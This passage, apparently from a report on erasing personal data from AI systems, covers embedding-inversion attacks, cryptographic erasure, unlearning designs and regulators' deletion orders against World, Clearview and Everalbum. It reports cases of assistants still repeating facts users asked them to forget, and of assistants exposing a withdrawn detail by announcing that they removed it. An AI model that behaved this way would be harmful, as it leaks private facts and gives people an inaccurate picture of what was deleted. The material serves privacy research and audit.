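A tool trained on one embedding model cannot directly read another model's embeddings, and the same tool scored only 0.020 on OpenAI's. But an attacker may be able to translate them first. Suppose the attacker's model maps two sentences to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the victim's model maps the same sentences to (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The victim's embeddings are the attacker's rotated by a quarter turn, so the attacker can reverse the rotation on any stolen embedding. A stolen (−0.6, 0.8) becomes (0.8, 0.6), which the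 attacker's tool can read.

Real models have hundreds of dimensions and differ by more than a rotation, so an attacker has to estimate the translation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two methods. ALGEN learns the translation from a small number of leaked embeddings and queries to the victim's model. Zero2Text needs no leaked pairs of texts and embeddings for training, and improves its translation as it compares candidate sentences with the stolen embeddings. An attack's success depends on the quality of the translation. When Chakraborttii and colleagues rotated their embeddings with a secret matrix, the recovery score fell from 0.207 to 0.073, about what the tool's generic prose scores when the embeddings are pure noise. Reversing the rotation brought the score back to 0.215. Hiding embeddings behind a fixed transformation therefore fails once an intruder finds the matrix,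 for example in the server's configuration files. The team also reports that recovery carries over to other models, but they only compared the same reconstructed texts using three other embedding models, which does not show that anybody could invert those models' embeddings.

### Destroying the key

Cryptographic erasure avoids the search for copies. The association creates a random key for Hanneke, encrypts her letter, passages, embeddings and log entries with it before writing them to disk, and stores the key separately. When she asks for deletion, the association destroys the key. Every encrypted copy becomes unreadable at once, including those on backups that nobody has located.

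NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88) sets conditions for erasing data by destroying the encryption key. According to the July 2025 draft (NIST, 2025), an organisation should consider this method when it encrypted all the data before storing them, knows where the keys are and can erase every copy. It should not rely on the method if it switched encryption on after storing sensitive data, or does not know whether it did. The draft also warns about keys held in backups or by a third party, and about software that keeps keys in ordinary files. For cloud storage, where the customer cannot reach the physical disks, it says that destroying the key may be the only workable option. The final version (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), published in September, adds guidance on erasing keys and clarifies when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable, according to NIST's summary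 of the changes.

These conditions expose a weakness in the remedy that Chakraborttii and colleagues propose for vector indexes. In the procedure they tested, the system encrypts a person's embeddings only when the person asks for deletion, then discards the key. This takes 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings, but the embeddings were on disk unencrypted until then, so anyone with an earlier backup can still read them. They raise the same objection to rebuilding the index. They also found that deleting a key from an ordinary SQLite database leaves it in unused parts of the file, where an intruder could recover it.

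Even a key that encrypts the data from the start does not automatically cover new text the system writes from that data. The assistant has to decrypt Hanneke's letter to summarise it, and the summary is a separate text. If the system stores the summary unencrypted or under another key, destroying the letter's key does not make the summary unreadable.

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how much survives in this way. They planted 71 invented secrets, such as door codes, in ten long conversations and had a language model write the memory entries. They then deleted the messages that contained the secrets and gave an attacker all the stored files and the current keys. Ordinary deletion left 70 of the 71 secrets recoverable, at least in part. Giving each record its own key and destroying the keys of the deleted messages still left 67 recoverable, and the attacker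 could read 60 of those exactly in entries the model had written.

Their own system, Linera, calculates the key of each memory entry from the keys of everything in the model's context when it wrote the entry. If the assistant wrote its note from Hanneke's letter and two messages, the note's key depends on all three, and destroying the letter's key makes the note unreadable too. The attacker recovered none of the 71 secrets.

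This protection erases more entries when the model reads a lot at once, because an entry survives only if the person keeps every message it was written from. If a random 1% of messages are deleted, an entry written from 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving (0.99^100), and one written from four messages has a 96% chance. In the test, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of entries when the model summarised whole conversations together with earlier summaries, but 3.8% when it read four messages at a time. Rewriting the lost entries from the surviving messages restored the quality of the assistant's answers.

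A single key for each person would be simpler, and it would work if Hanneke wanted to leave altogether and the system had stored everything about her under that key. It would not help if she wanted to remove only her blood group, or if the assistant had written one summary about thirty tenants on a waiting list. Ameur and colleagues also point out that no key can remove a fact that the person repeated in another message, that somebody copied earlier, or that a model has already learned.

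### Asking an assistant to forget

Hanneke may tell an assistant to forget her blood group. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 135 such requests in invented conversations, using six memory systems with up to three language models. To pass, a system had to stop giving the fact, resist five kinds of trick question, still learn similar facts and keep unrelated ones. No combination of system and model passed more than two requests.

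The standard is strict, since one wrong answer about an unrelated fact is enough to fail. But the memory systems also responded correctly to only 7% to 41% of direct questions about what they were supposed to forget. The simplest system stored the request to forget as another message. LangMem, among the better systems at forgetting, also deleted facts nobody had mentioned, such as a street address. When users replaced a fact instead of deleting it, the systems with the two stronger models usually gave the new value, but they often gave the old one in response to trick questions.

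Xie and colleagues made their requests only in conversation, so a delete button might work better. But Ameur and colleagues found that the delete function of mem0, a widely used memory system, writes the old text of a deleted entry into a history table.

Commercial assistants have similar gaps, as examples in Ohrimenko's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) show. ChatGPT repeated a fact that the user had asked it to forget. Copilot did so even after the user had also removed the fact from its saved memories, because the chat history still contained it. Gemini lets users delete individual prompts, but its later replies still implied what the deleted prompts had contained. These single cases do not show how often this happens. Ohrimenko proposes deleting every reply that the model wrote with the deleted message in its context, then every reply that drew on those replies, and limiting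 what the model sees to keep the chain of dependent replies short.

Some research on "forgetting" has an aim other than deletion. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), the most common method lowers the ranking of old records so that they are used less. A question that closely matches one of these records can still retrieve it.

An assistant can also reveal a fact by announcing that it has removed it. Suppose Hanneke has an assistant draft a letter to a contractor and then asks it to leave out her blood group. The assistant does so, but begins its reply by saying that it has removed the reference to O negative. If she forwards the whole reply, the contractor learns her blood group. Zhang, Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *Nothing to See Here*, found statements about the edit in 8.8% of 26,753 replies to requests for changes in public chats. In their tests with six models, about half of the texts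 contained such a statement after the user had withdrawn an item, and a reader who saw only the text could identify the item in about 13% of cases. Even when the model was told that the recipient would see its entire reply, 36.4% of texts contained such statements.

Most of the announcements came before or after the letter itself, so copying only the letter avoids most of the risk. These tests looked at drafts, not stored memories, but an assistant that logs its replies would also keep the announcements.

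### Which copies an operator can reliably delete

Record deletion is still firmest with lookup, because the operator can find the entries that contain the fact and the language model's weights do not depend on those entries. Once the association has removed the letter, the passage and the embedding and rebuilt the index, the search can no longer supply Hanneke's blood group from that letter. To establish this, the association needs only a record of which passages and embeddings came from which document, and does not have to train a reference model.

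The association can clear cached answers without checking whose data they contain, since the system can compute them again. Backups, and logs needed for security or accounting, are harder to clear, so the association should encrypt them from the start. If a backup isn't encrypted, Hanneke has to wait until the association overwrites it. If the association restores that backup first, it has to repeat every deletion it has made since the backup was created.

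The association can reliably delete the summary only if the system recorded what the assistant had read when it wrote it. Without that record, the safe choice is to delete every summary that might draw on the letter, including useful ones.

The association can also delete the fine-tuning file, but if it has trained a model on the file, Hanneke has to ask for influence removal, and she faces the same difficulties as with the developer's models. The association can avoid this by keeping tenants' records out of training data. If it has sent the letter to a contractor or an outside software service, it can pass on her request, but as Xu and colleagues point out, an acknowledgement from another organisation does not verify that the data are gone.

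## Can a model be built so that one person's contribution can be switched off?

Keeping personal records out of training data means losing what a model could learn from them. Several recent designs try to keep that benefit and still honour later removal requests by deciding before training which part of the model each contribution will affect. SISA already did this with its shards, but it retrains a shard for every request, which the newer designs aim to avoid. Whether they remove a person's influence depends on which data the developer used to train the remaining weights.

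### A memory entry for each photograph

Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues built an image classifier called MUNKEY that keeps part of what it learns outside the network (*Models Designed to Forget*, 2026). One of their tests uses photographs of skin conditions. Suppose a hospital trains the model on such photographs, including some of a patient named Hanneke. For each photograph, the system stores a key and a token. The key is an embedding from a separate, fixed network. The token is a list of 128 numbers that training adjusts along with the classifier's weights. The classifier predicts the condition from a photograph and its token.

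During training, the system sometimes withholds the photograph and sometimes the token, so that the classifier learns to use both. To prepare for new patients, whose photographs have no tokens, the system substitutes the tokens of similar photographs in a fifth of training cases. In use, it finds the four stored keys closest to the new photograph, makes a prediction with each of their tokens and averages the results.

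If Hanneke withdraws her consent, the hospital deletes the entries for her photographs. This takes almost no time, whereas the methods that alter a trained network took between 23 seconds and five minutes on the same data. But the hospital also trained the classifier's shared weights on her photographs, and deleting the entries doesn't change those weights. Laguna and colleagues say that their training encourages the classifier to put whatever is specific to one photograph into that photograph's token, but they offer no formal guarantee.

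A comparison with a retrained reference model of the same design suggests that a little of the deleted data's influence remains. After a random tenth of the skin photographs was deleted, MUNKEY classified 84.0% of the deleted ones correctly, compared with 80.3% for the reference. On a task with 100 categories of everyday images, the figures were 80.8% and 76.1%. A membership test ranked a deleted picture above one that the model never used 51.2% of the time on the skin photographs and 53.3% on the 100 categories, where guessing would give 50%. On an easier task with ten categories, the test scored 51.4% for a network of 5.5 million weights and 55.6% for one of 86 million. This is only one comparison of network sizes, but it is a bad sign for using the design in much larger models.

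MUNKEY classified 81.1% of new skin photographs correctly, compared with 76.5% for an ordinary network of the same size. Much of this advantage comes from the network that makes the keys, which had already trained on a large public collection. When the team trained that network on a fifth of the skin photographs instead, accuracy fell to 74.4%. Deleting one patient's entries can change the predictions for similar patients, but accuracy fell by three percentage points at most, even when the team deleted every photograph's nearest neighbour.

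Deleting a patient's record is a problem because each key is an embedding of a patient's photograph, so the memory resembles a gallery. The team's software deletes an entry by setting its similarity to minus infinity, which stops the search from returning it. The embedding stays stored until the hospital erases it, as in vector databases that only mark entries as deleted.

### A module for each data owner

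*FLEXOLMO* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model, FlexOlmo, that is trained separately on each owner's data. It is a mixture of experts, so each layer contains several alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a router that chooses among them for each word. Developers usually train the router and all the experts together. For FlexOlmo, a central developer first trains a model on public web text. Each data owner adds one expert to a copy of this model and trains it on the owner's data, while the copied weights stay frozen. The owner also trains a short list of numbers that the router uses to match text to that expert. It then sends back the expert and the list, but keeps the text.

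Suppose Hanneke's housing association contributes an expert trained on its tenancy files and later withdraws it. The operator deletes the expert and its entry in the router. The public model and the other experts were not trained on the files, so the remaining model never trained on them. Shi and colleagues describe this as guaranteed complete removal, and for their basic procedure the guarantee follows from how the model is built.

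An optional last step makes the removal of one owner's contribution slightly less complete. The operator can tune the router on public documents that resemble each owner's data, selected by a classifier trained on the private data. The choice of documents, and therefore the routing for everyone, then depends a little on the private files. An operator that uses this step should repeat it after each withdrawal, without the documents selected for the owner who left.

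Separation at this level reduces accuracy only slightly. The team trained experts on seven collections, including news, computer code and Reddit posts, and built models with up to 37 billion weights. Across 31 tests, the combined model improved on the public model by 41% on average. It also beat an ordinary mixture of experts that trained on all the data with the same amount of computation. But when an expert is withdrawn, the operator loses whatever that expert had added.

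The owner keeps the text but shares the expert's weights, and a language model can reproduce passages from its training data. Anyone who copied the expert before the owner withdrew it can keep using it. Shi and colleagues point out that owners can limit what the weights reveal by training with differential privacy.

Hanneke's contribution cannot be switched off on its own in this design, because the data owner is the association. If she asks for removal, the association must either withdraw its whole expert or retrain it without her file. This is sharded training with organisations as the shards, so the other organisations do not have to retrain their experts.

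### A branch that the developer can disable

Chen and colleagues make the strongest claim for MoME, their design for systems that match pictures of a person or vehicle across cameras. MoME divides one network into core weights and a branch, and adds the branch's numbers to the core's. Suppose a core layer multiplies its input by 1.2 and adds 0.1, so an input of 0.5 gives 0.7. If the branch holds 0.3 and −0.2 for this layer, turning the branch on makes the layer multiply by 1.5 and subtract 0.1, which gives 0.65. Turning the branch off returns the output to exactly 0.7.

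Before training, the developer lists the people whose data it will have to remove. Each round of training then has two steps.

1. The developer switches the branch off, shows the network pictures of the people who will stay, and calculates changes to the core only.
2. It switches the branch on, freezes the core, shows the network pictures of everybody, and calculates changes to the branch only.

When the core is finished, the developer sets the branch to the difference between the core and an ordinary model trained on everybody, then trains the branch further on all the data while keeping the core fixed. The core and branch together then form the full model, and removing the branch leaves a model without the listed people's contributions.

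The proof that the core does not depend on those people goes round by round. The core starts from weights that the developer did not train on their pictures. If it is independent of them before a round, it is still independent afterwards, because only pictures of other people changed it. The guarantee fails if their pictures reach the core by another route, which can easily happen, so the team listed and checked eleven possible routes.

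- Skipped updates: training software discards an update when a calculation produces an invalid number. In the original code, an invalid result from step 2 would also have cancelled the core's update, so the core would have depended on the content of the listed people's pictures. The team rewrote the code to decide separately for each part.
- Random numbers: both steps draw on one stream of random numbers, so the quantity of listed pictures affects the random choices in step 1, though their content does not. Switching step 2 off changed the core by 1.26% of its length. For comparison, the core differs from a model retrained on the same data by about 13%.
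- Running averages: some layers near the output store running averages of the data that pass through them, and step 2 updates these. The system reads its embeddings before those layers, and changing the averages did not alter the embeddings by a single bit. Another network that the team tested, ResNet-50, has such layers throughout. The team did not freeze them there, so this route stayed open.
- Starting weights: the core begins from a network that somebody else trained on public pictures. If Hanneke was among them, the proof does not cover her.

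Chen and colleagues tested MoME on two picture collections of people and one of vehicles. They deleted a random half of the people or vehicles and kept only four pictures of each one that remained. The search columns show mean average precision, in per cent. The membership columns show the percentage of deleted pictures that a membership test found at a false positive rate of 1%, so a score of 1 is no better than guessing.

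| Collection | Search: trained on everyone | Search: retrained | Search: core | Membership: trained on everyone | Membership: retrained | Membership: core |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501, 751 people | 88.0 | 71.4 | 75.3 | 78.4 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| VeRi-776, 576 vehicles | 82.3 | 37.3 | 42.5 | 25.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| RegDB, 206 people, ordinary and thermal cameras | 64.7 | 45.4 | 57.0 | 16.9 | 1.1 | 2.0 |

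With the branch on, search was about as accurate as with the model trained on everyone. Vehicles were the exception on the membership test. Over five versions of each model, the test found about 285 of 18,295 deleted vehicle pictures in the core and about 176 in the retrained models, and the team does not claim that the two are equivalent for vehicles.

The core searches better than the retrained reference, mostly because the test used only four pictures per person, and retraining works badly with so few. When the team kept all the pictures of the remaining people, the retrained model scored 82.5 and the core 82.2. The core also learned partly by imitating three to five models that the team had already retrained without the deleted people. Leaving out step 2 produced almost the same core. In effect, the core is a retrained model that the developer prepares in advance, and the advantage is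 that no training remains to be done when the removal takes effect.

Switching off the branch does not stop the system from matching pictures of the same person, and neither does retraining the model. The 96.8% that Chen and colleagues reported for a retrained model was for a single person. Across all the deleted people in Market-1501, the retrained model ranked another picture of the right person first in 90.3% of searches, and the core ranks their pictures slightly better.

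### Checking the switch with Forgetting-Rank

The core can do better than a retrained model on pictures that neither has trained on, so a lower error on a deleted picture may reflect skill rather than memory. Chen and colleagues therefore compare the core with other models made by the same procedure without the deleted pictures. For each deleted picture, they count the comparison models with a lower error than the core, add a half, and divide by the total number of models, including the core.

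Suppose that five comparison models have errors of 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.0 on one of Hanneke's pictures. If the core's error is 1.5, three models do better, so its rank is 3.5/6, or 0.58. If the core had memorised the picture, its error might be 0.1, for a rank of 0.5/6, or 0.08. A core that never trained on the pictures is equally likely to take any position, so its average rank, the Forgetting-Rank, should be about 0.5. The core's Forgetting-Rank was 0.538, 0.487 and 0.494 on the three collections, within the range found when retrained models were compared with each other. With the branch on, it fell to 0.1 on Market-1501, the lowest possible value in that comparison.

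To find out what the test would catch, the team trained models that were supposed to exclude 676 people from the core's training data but secretly included some of them. With 14 people included, the overall average was 0.51, which gave no sign of a violation. Sorting the 676 people by their individual averages exposed it, because all 14 were among the 15 lowest. With 34 people included, the overall average also fell noticeably, and 31 of them were among the 34 lowest. The ordinary membership tests also detected nothing with fewer than 34 people included.

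These figures make the test look somewhat better than it is. The comparison models in this experiment had a spread of only 0.008, while retrained models under the main test conditions had a spread of 0.085. The method also cannot detect a flaw in the procedure itself, since every comparison model would share the flaw and the ranks would still average a half. It works better than membership tests for small requests. When the team restricted a membership test to five deleted people, its margin of error grew from 0.02 to 0.15 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, so a clean result would have been very weak evidence of deletion.

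### Knowing in advance who will leave

Before training the core, the developer must identify the people whose contributions may need to be switched off, because withholding new updates does not remove the effects of earlier ones. Chen and colleagues tried adding the branch to a model that had already trained on everyone. All four variants searched as well as the original, but a membership test scored between 0.967 and 0.991 on them, compared with 0.511 on a retrained model.

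They argue that the condition is realistic for matching people across cameras, since the organisation that trains the model also has to honour the deletion requests. But although that organisation knows whose pictures it holds, it doesn't know who will object later. When 23andMe collected its customers' data, it could not have listed the ones who would ask for deletion after its bankruptcy. A developer that knew who they were could instead leave those people out of the training data from the start.

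The design makes most sense when permission ends on a known date. If Hanneke allows the use of her pictures for two years, or a licence for a whole collection expires, the developer can run the full model until then and the core afterwards. Chen and colleagues state that a developer who keeps the branch has deleted nothing, so the developer must delete it, along with the ordinary model trained on everyone and any intermediate versions.

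### Subtracting what a model has learned

*Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (Sweeney, 2026) explains why subtracting the change that one training stage made to a model's weights does not undo that stage if further training followed. Suppose a model has two weights, both 0, and training on Hanneke's file adds 1 to the first, giving (1, 0). The developer then trains the model to refuse certain questions. This second stage halves the first weight and raises the second by 2 plus 0.4 times the old first weight, giving (0.5, 2.4). Subtracting the first stage's change of (1, 0) leaves (−0.5, 2.4), whereas training without her file would have produced (0, 2).

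Subtracting the original change, (1, 0), gives (−0.5, 2.4). Subtracting half of that change corrects the first weight, but no multiple of (1, 0) can correct the second, because later training moved part of the memory into that weight.

Sweeney's remedy is to run the second stage again, starting from a model with the memory subtracted, (−1, 0). This gives (−0.5, 1.6). Half the difference between the two final models, (0.5, 0.4), is what the memory had become by the end. Subtracting it from (0.5, 2.4) leaves (0, 2), the right answer. Real training is less simple, so the answer there is approximate. Sweeney proves that for small changes the remaining error shrinks with the square of the memory's size, so halving the memory cuts the error to a quarter, whereas with plain subtraction it generally cuts the error only to half.

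In the experiments, three small language models learned 64 random codes attached to project names, then learned to refuse questions about those projects. Plain and corrected subtraction then hid the codes about equally well, and a test distinguished the true code from a decoy only slightly better than chance. Corrected subtraction preserved the refusals better. On a scale where 0 is the unedited model and 1 is a model that never learned the codes, it scored between 0.33 and 0.44 higher than plain subtraction, and it was better in all 60 trials. Removing a person's data by plain subtraction can therefore damage safety training that the developer added later.

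The correction requires the developer to have saved the model from before the memory stage and to repeat all the later training once. Repeating that training from the saved model itself would be simpler, take the same amount of computation, and give the exact answer, (0, 2). Sweeney prefers editing because it preserves particular features of the model already in use that a retrained one would lack. Hanneke has no interest in those features, so the retrained model serves her better.

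### One request each from a million people

| Design | What the operator can remove | How | Training data behind the remaining weights | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUNKEY | One photograph | Delete its key and token | Everything, including the deleted photograph | Close to retraining the same design |
| FlexOlmo | One owner's dataset | Delete the expert and its router entry | Public text and the other owners' data | Loses what the expert added |
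| MoME | A group named before training | Delete the branch | The remaining people's pictures and the public starting data | Close to retraining without the group |
| Process sidecars | One stage of training | Subtract its estimated effect | Everything, with an approximate correction | Keeps later refusals better than plain subtraction |

Suppose a developer holds forty photographs of each of a million people, and 1% of those people ask to withdraw every year. That is 10,000 unpredictable requests a year, or about 27 a day, each from a different person.

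MUNKEY can handle this volume. In its compact version, each entry takes 512 bytes, so 40 million photographs need about 20 gigabytes. Each deletion request removes forty entries. Laguna and colleagues found that the time per training step stayed about the same as the memory grew from 1,000 to 100,000 entries, though they have not tested anything near 40 million. But deletion requests don't change the shared weights. After a year, the weights would still reflect 400,000 deleted photographs, with no limit on how much anyone could learn about those photographs from the weights.

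The designs with firmer guarantees work only for groups. A FlexOlmo expert has billions of weights, and forty photographs or one tenancy file could not train it usefully, so training a separate expert for each of a million people is not feasible. With seven owners, 27 removal requests a day would mean about four per owner, and each owner would have to retrain constantly or make people wait. Smaller groups would reduce the computation needed for retraining, but each expert would learn from less data.

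MoME has a single branch, so switching it off for Hanneke also removes what the model learned from everyone else in it. To remove only her, the developer would have to make a new branch. The published recipe starts from an ordinary model trained on everyone, so the developer would first have to retrain that model without her. A branch that starts from zero avoids this, but its search score on Market-1501 was only 82.0, compared with 88.0 for the ordinary model. A branch for each person would be no better, because the finished branch stores a change for practically every weight, so it is about as large as the core.

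Subtraction is the least practical method at this scale. The developer would need a separate training stage for each person, and removing someone from the middle of the sequence would require repeating half a million later stages.

It is hard to separate people's contributions without losing accuracy, because a model becomes accurate by combining what it learns from many people. Weights that depend on one person have very little to learn from. Developers can reduce this loss by grouping people whose permission ends on the same date, so that one switch serves them all. For requests that nobody can predict, combining deletion with retraining may work better. The developer could delete Hanneke's memory entries on the day she asks and leave her photographs out of the next scheduled retraining. She would have to wait for the retraining to remove the photographs' influence, but the developer could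 tell her the date.

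## What have courts and regulators ordered, and how was it checked?

If the developer lets that date pass, Hanneke can complain to a data protection authority. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an authority can order an organisation to erase personal data, even without a complaint. In December 2024 BayLDA, which supervises private companies in Bavaria, used this power against World, formerly Worldcoin, a project that scans people's irises so they can prove online that they are unique human beings.

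### Why World resisted deletion

Suppose Hanneke signs up for World. A device called the Orb photographs her eyes and turns the pictures into an iris code, a string of zeros and ones. World's servers compare her code with every stored code by Hamming distance, which BioHashing also uses. If no stored code is close to hers, the system stores her code, records a public key from her phone on a blockchain and pays her in World's own cryptocurrency. The key is her World ID, which lets her show a website that she is a registered human without revealing which one.

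Hanneke has no further use for the iris code, but World needs it to detect whether she registers again. If she could have the code deleted, she could register a second time unnoticed. World's app therefore listed the code among her account data and marked it as impossible to delete. The Worldcoin Foundation, the Cayman Islands body responsible for the data, had asked for her consent only to the first comparison. The Foundation relied on its own "legitimate interest", a GDPR ground that does not depend on consent, to keep the code and compare later registrants with it, so withdrawing her consent would not have removed the code.

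World had a financial reason to stop repeat registrations, since it pays people for each one. Websites that rely on World IDs also had a reason to want them stopped. If a forum blocks Hanneke for abuse, she could have her code deleted, register again and return with a new World ID that the forum wouldn't recognize as hers.

BayLDA decided that neither reason justified keeping everybody's code permanently. Somebody who leaves and later returns still has only one valid World ID, so bots stay out. Storing codes for a limited time would be enough to discourage people from collecting the payment repeatedly. Before deleting a person's code, the system could check whether any connected service has blocked that person, and keep the code only if one has. BayLDA objected that the existing design put every user under general suspicion. It added that the EU's highest court does not let even the police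 keep biometric data without limit, so a private company has no broader right to do so.

These alternatives have weaknesses. BayLDA assumed that few people would re-register for a coin worth about two dollars, but Nairobi Law Monthly (2026) reports that thousands of Kenyans queued for the Orb in August 2023. Asking services about blocks could also show World which services Hanneke uses, unless the query hides this. Time limits could still help an aid agency that checks for double enrolment, because it could delete its templates when a distribution ends.

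### Splitting the code did not count as erasing it

BayLDA ordered the Foundation to erase the iris codes it had collected through its European business between 24 July 2023 and 13 December 2024. The Foundation had told BayLDA that it no longer had any. In May 2024 it had introduced secure multiparty computation, which splits each code into shares that different companies hold.

Suppose Hanneke's code is 1,0,1. One company stores (5, −2, 3) and the other stores (−4, 2, −2), and the two lists add up to her code. To compare her code with a newcomer's, 1,1,1, each company adds its own number wherever the new code has a 0 and subtracts it wherever there is a 1. The first company gets −5 + 2 − 3 = −6 and the second gets 4 − 2 + 2 = 4. Adding both results to the number of ones in the new code gives −6 + 4 + 3 = 1, the number of positions in which the two codes differ. Neither company has seen Hanneke's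 stored code. Real systems choose the lists so that one alone reveals nothing.

The Foundation concluded that the shares were not personal data and that it had no duty to delete them. BayLDA disagreed, because anyone who combines the shares gets the full code back. One of the two companies holding the shares was the Foundation's own subsidiary, the other belonged to the group that had developed the Orb, and both used Amazon's cloud. Both also received each newcomer's code in readable form during registration. BayLDA therefore ordered the Foundation to erase the shares too. It kept its order to erase the original codes in place because it could not yet verify that they were gone.

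The Foundation also argued that an iris code carries no name and that nobody can rebuild an iris from it. BayLDA answered that the law does not require a code to be reversible to count as biometric data. If an organisation can compute the code from a person's eye and use it to tell her apart from others, the code is her biometric data. By the same reasoning, a protected template that nobody can invert is still Hanneke's biometric data, and her employer cannot offer irreversibility as a substitute for deletion.

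The erasure orders cover only the codes and the shares. Some users had separately agreed to let World keep the original images, so that they would not have to visit an Orb again if the coding algorithm changed. An operator that keeps these images can compute a new iris code at any time. Clearview could likewise compute a new face template from the photographs left on its servers in the Hamburg case.

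### What counted as proof

The Foundation had one week from when the decision became definitive to erase the data, and one more week to confirm the erasure in writing and explain how it was done. BayLDA threatened a penalty of €50,000, the most that Bavarian law allows, for each failure to erase and €5,000 for each failure to report. It reserved the right to impose fines separately.

The first evidence of deletion would therefore come from the organisation, which BayLDA assumed had a considerable interest in not complying. A written explanation is still useful, because it commits the organisation to an account that inspectors can test. In September 2023, BayLDA had visited two of the companies involved. But inspections need staff, and BayLDA had 43 posts in 2025, when it received just under 10,000 submissions, 61% more than the year before, according to its annual report, *15. Tätigkeitsbericht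 2025* (2026).

The company told the authority that it would appeal, according to BayLDA's *First results of the “Worldcoin” investigation* (2024). BeInCrypto's *German Regulator Orders Worldcoin to Delete User Iris Scans* reported that the company had appealed, arguing that the decision dealt with outdated practices. Because the deadlines start only when the decision becomes final, the appeal postpones the ordered erasure.

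In October 2022 the French data protection authority, CNIL, fined Clearview €20 million and gave it two months to delete the data of people in France. The company had to prove that it had complied but sent no evidence, and in 2023 CNIL imposed a further penalty of €5.2 million. That penalty doesn't establish whether the data still exist.

According to Nairobi Law Monthly, Kenya's High Court found in May 2025 that World had collected biometric data unlawfully, citing a lack of proper privacy assessments and concerns about coerced consent. The court ordered World to delete the data permanently under the supervision of the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner. On 20 January 2026, the office confirmed that the company had done so.

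Supervision by a regulator should be stronger evidence than a company's own letter, but its value depends on what the regulator examined, which the article does not describe. The confirmation it quotes is also missing a verb: "the Data Controller has all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens". The rest of the article makes clear that this means the data was deleted, but a Kenyan who wanted to rely on the confirmation would need to know which databases, shares and backups it covered.

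### Erasure in ordinary organisations

Most requests to erase data never reach a court. Thirty-two data protection authorities asked organisations across Europe in 2025 how they handle such requests, and 764 answered. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, reported the results in *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026). It rated overall compliance as "average" and identified seven recurring problems, including missing procedures, poor training and misuse of the legal exceptions.

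Two of the problems matter especially for unchangeable attributes. Some organisations respond to deletion requests by anonymising the data, and do it badly. If the housing association replaced Hanneke's name with a number but kept her date of birth, sex and district, those details could still identify her, as in the earlier example of a city of a million people. Organisations also struggle to delete data from backups. The EDPB suggests further guidance on what the GDPR's phrase "without undue delay" means for backups, so an operator has little to go on when deciding how long Hanneke's blood group may stay in one.

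These findings show which problems recur but not how common they are, because each authority chose whom to ask. Some contacted thousands of organisations, while those conducting formal investigations audited three to nine each. The EDPB (2026) counted nine authorities that conducted formal investigations and 23 that only gathered facts, mostly from organisations' own reports.

An organisation can refuse an erasure request if, for instance, the law requires it to keep the data or it needs them for legal claims. BayLDA interprets the legal claims exception narrowly and does not accept the mere possibility of a lawsuit as a reason to keep iris codes.

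Hanneke can check part of the result herself by asking the association for a copy of all the data it holds about her, which is also her right under the GDPR. If she asks for the copy before requesting deletion, she can check the deletion against it. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) lists a ruling by the Administrative Court of Düsseldorf that an organisation may not erase personal data before it has answered an access request.

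EU law on such requests may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, to limit complaints about access requests made for purposes plainly unrelated to data protection. BayLDA welcomes the discussion in its annual report because many complainants use data protection law as leverage in disputes over custody, dismissal or insurance. Checking whether a deletion worked is a data protection purpose, so the change should not affect Hanneke's request. The original proposal would also have treated information as personal only for an organisation that can itself reasonably identify the person. That might help a company that holds one share of an iris code, but it would hardly help the Foundation, which could recombine the shares without much effort, according to BayLDA. The EU's Council and Parliament also agreed on amendments to the AI Act in 2026,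 but the right to erasure comes from the GDPR.

### Orders to destroy models

In the United States, regulators have ordered companies to destroy models as well as data. The best-known early case is the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 order against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The company had used its users' photos to develop face recognition technology for other businesses, and had broken a promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. The Commission ordered it to delete those photos, the face embeddings of users who had not expressly consented, and any models or algorithms developed with users' photos. The company had to confirm the deletions in writing.

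In December 2023 the Commission applied a similar remedy to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them, and tell other companies that had received them to do the same. It also had to stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

Destroying a model avoids the main technical difficulty of influence removal. Nobody has to compare the model with a retrained reference or choose an ε, because a model that no longer exists can't reveal or recognise anything. The auditor still has to find any copies, including those held by customers, and any models trained on the destroyed model's outputs. The operator also loses what the model learned from people who never objected. Destruction doesn't prevent people from being recognised later, since Everalbum's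 next face model could recognise people it had never trained on.

### Can unlearning satisfy a duty to erase?

Whether a European authority can require changes to a model depends first on whether the model contains personal data. According to a December 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a model trained on personal data may or may not be anonymous. A developer may call it anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract the personal training data from it, or obtain them through queries, is insignificant, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities decide case by case, using the developer's documentation and the results of its tests against attacks. If the training was unlawful, they may order the developer to erase the data concerned or, if that is not possible and the measure is proportionate, the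 whole training set or the model.

Researchers compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the data, but the EDPB considers what personal data someone could extract from the model. A filter that hides Hanneke's date of birth fails the EDPB's test if others can obtain the weights and remove the filter. An unlearning method without a proven bound may also fail, since further training can bring back forgotten facts, as it did in the *PrivUn* experiments. A certificate with a small ε would be much better evidence if it covered all of her data together.

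One side can therefore argue that unlearning satisfies the duty whenever it makes extraction sufficiently unlikely, because no personal data is then left to erase. Hutson and colleagues reply that unlearning may comply with the law in form but not in purpose. They note that legislators wrote deletion rights for records in databases, whereas a generative model generalises from its data. They also worry that companies could use an incomplete technical fix to escape accountability. For example, if Everalbum had only needed to unlearn the photographs of people who complained, it could have kept most of the benefit of the unlawful training.

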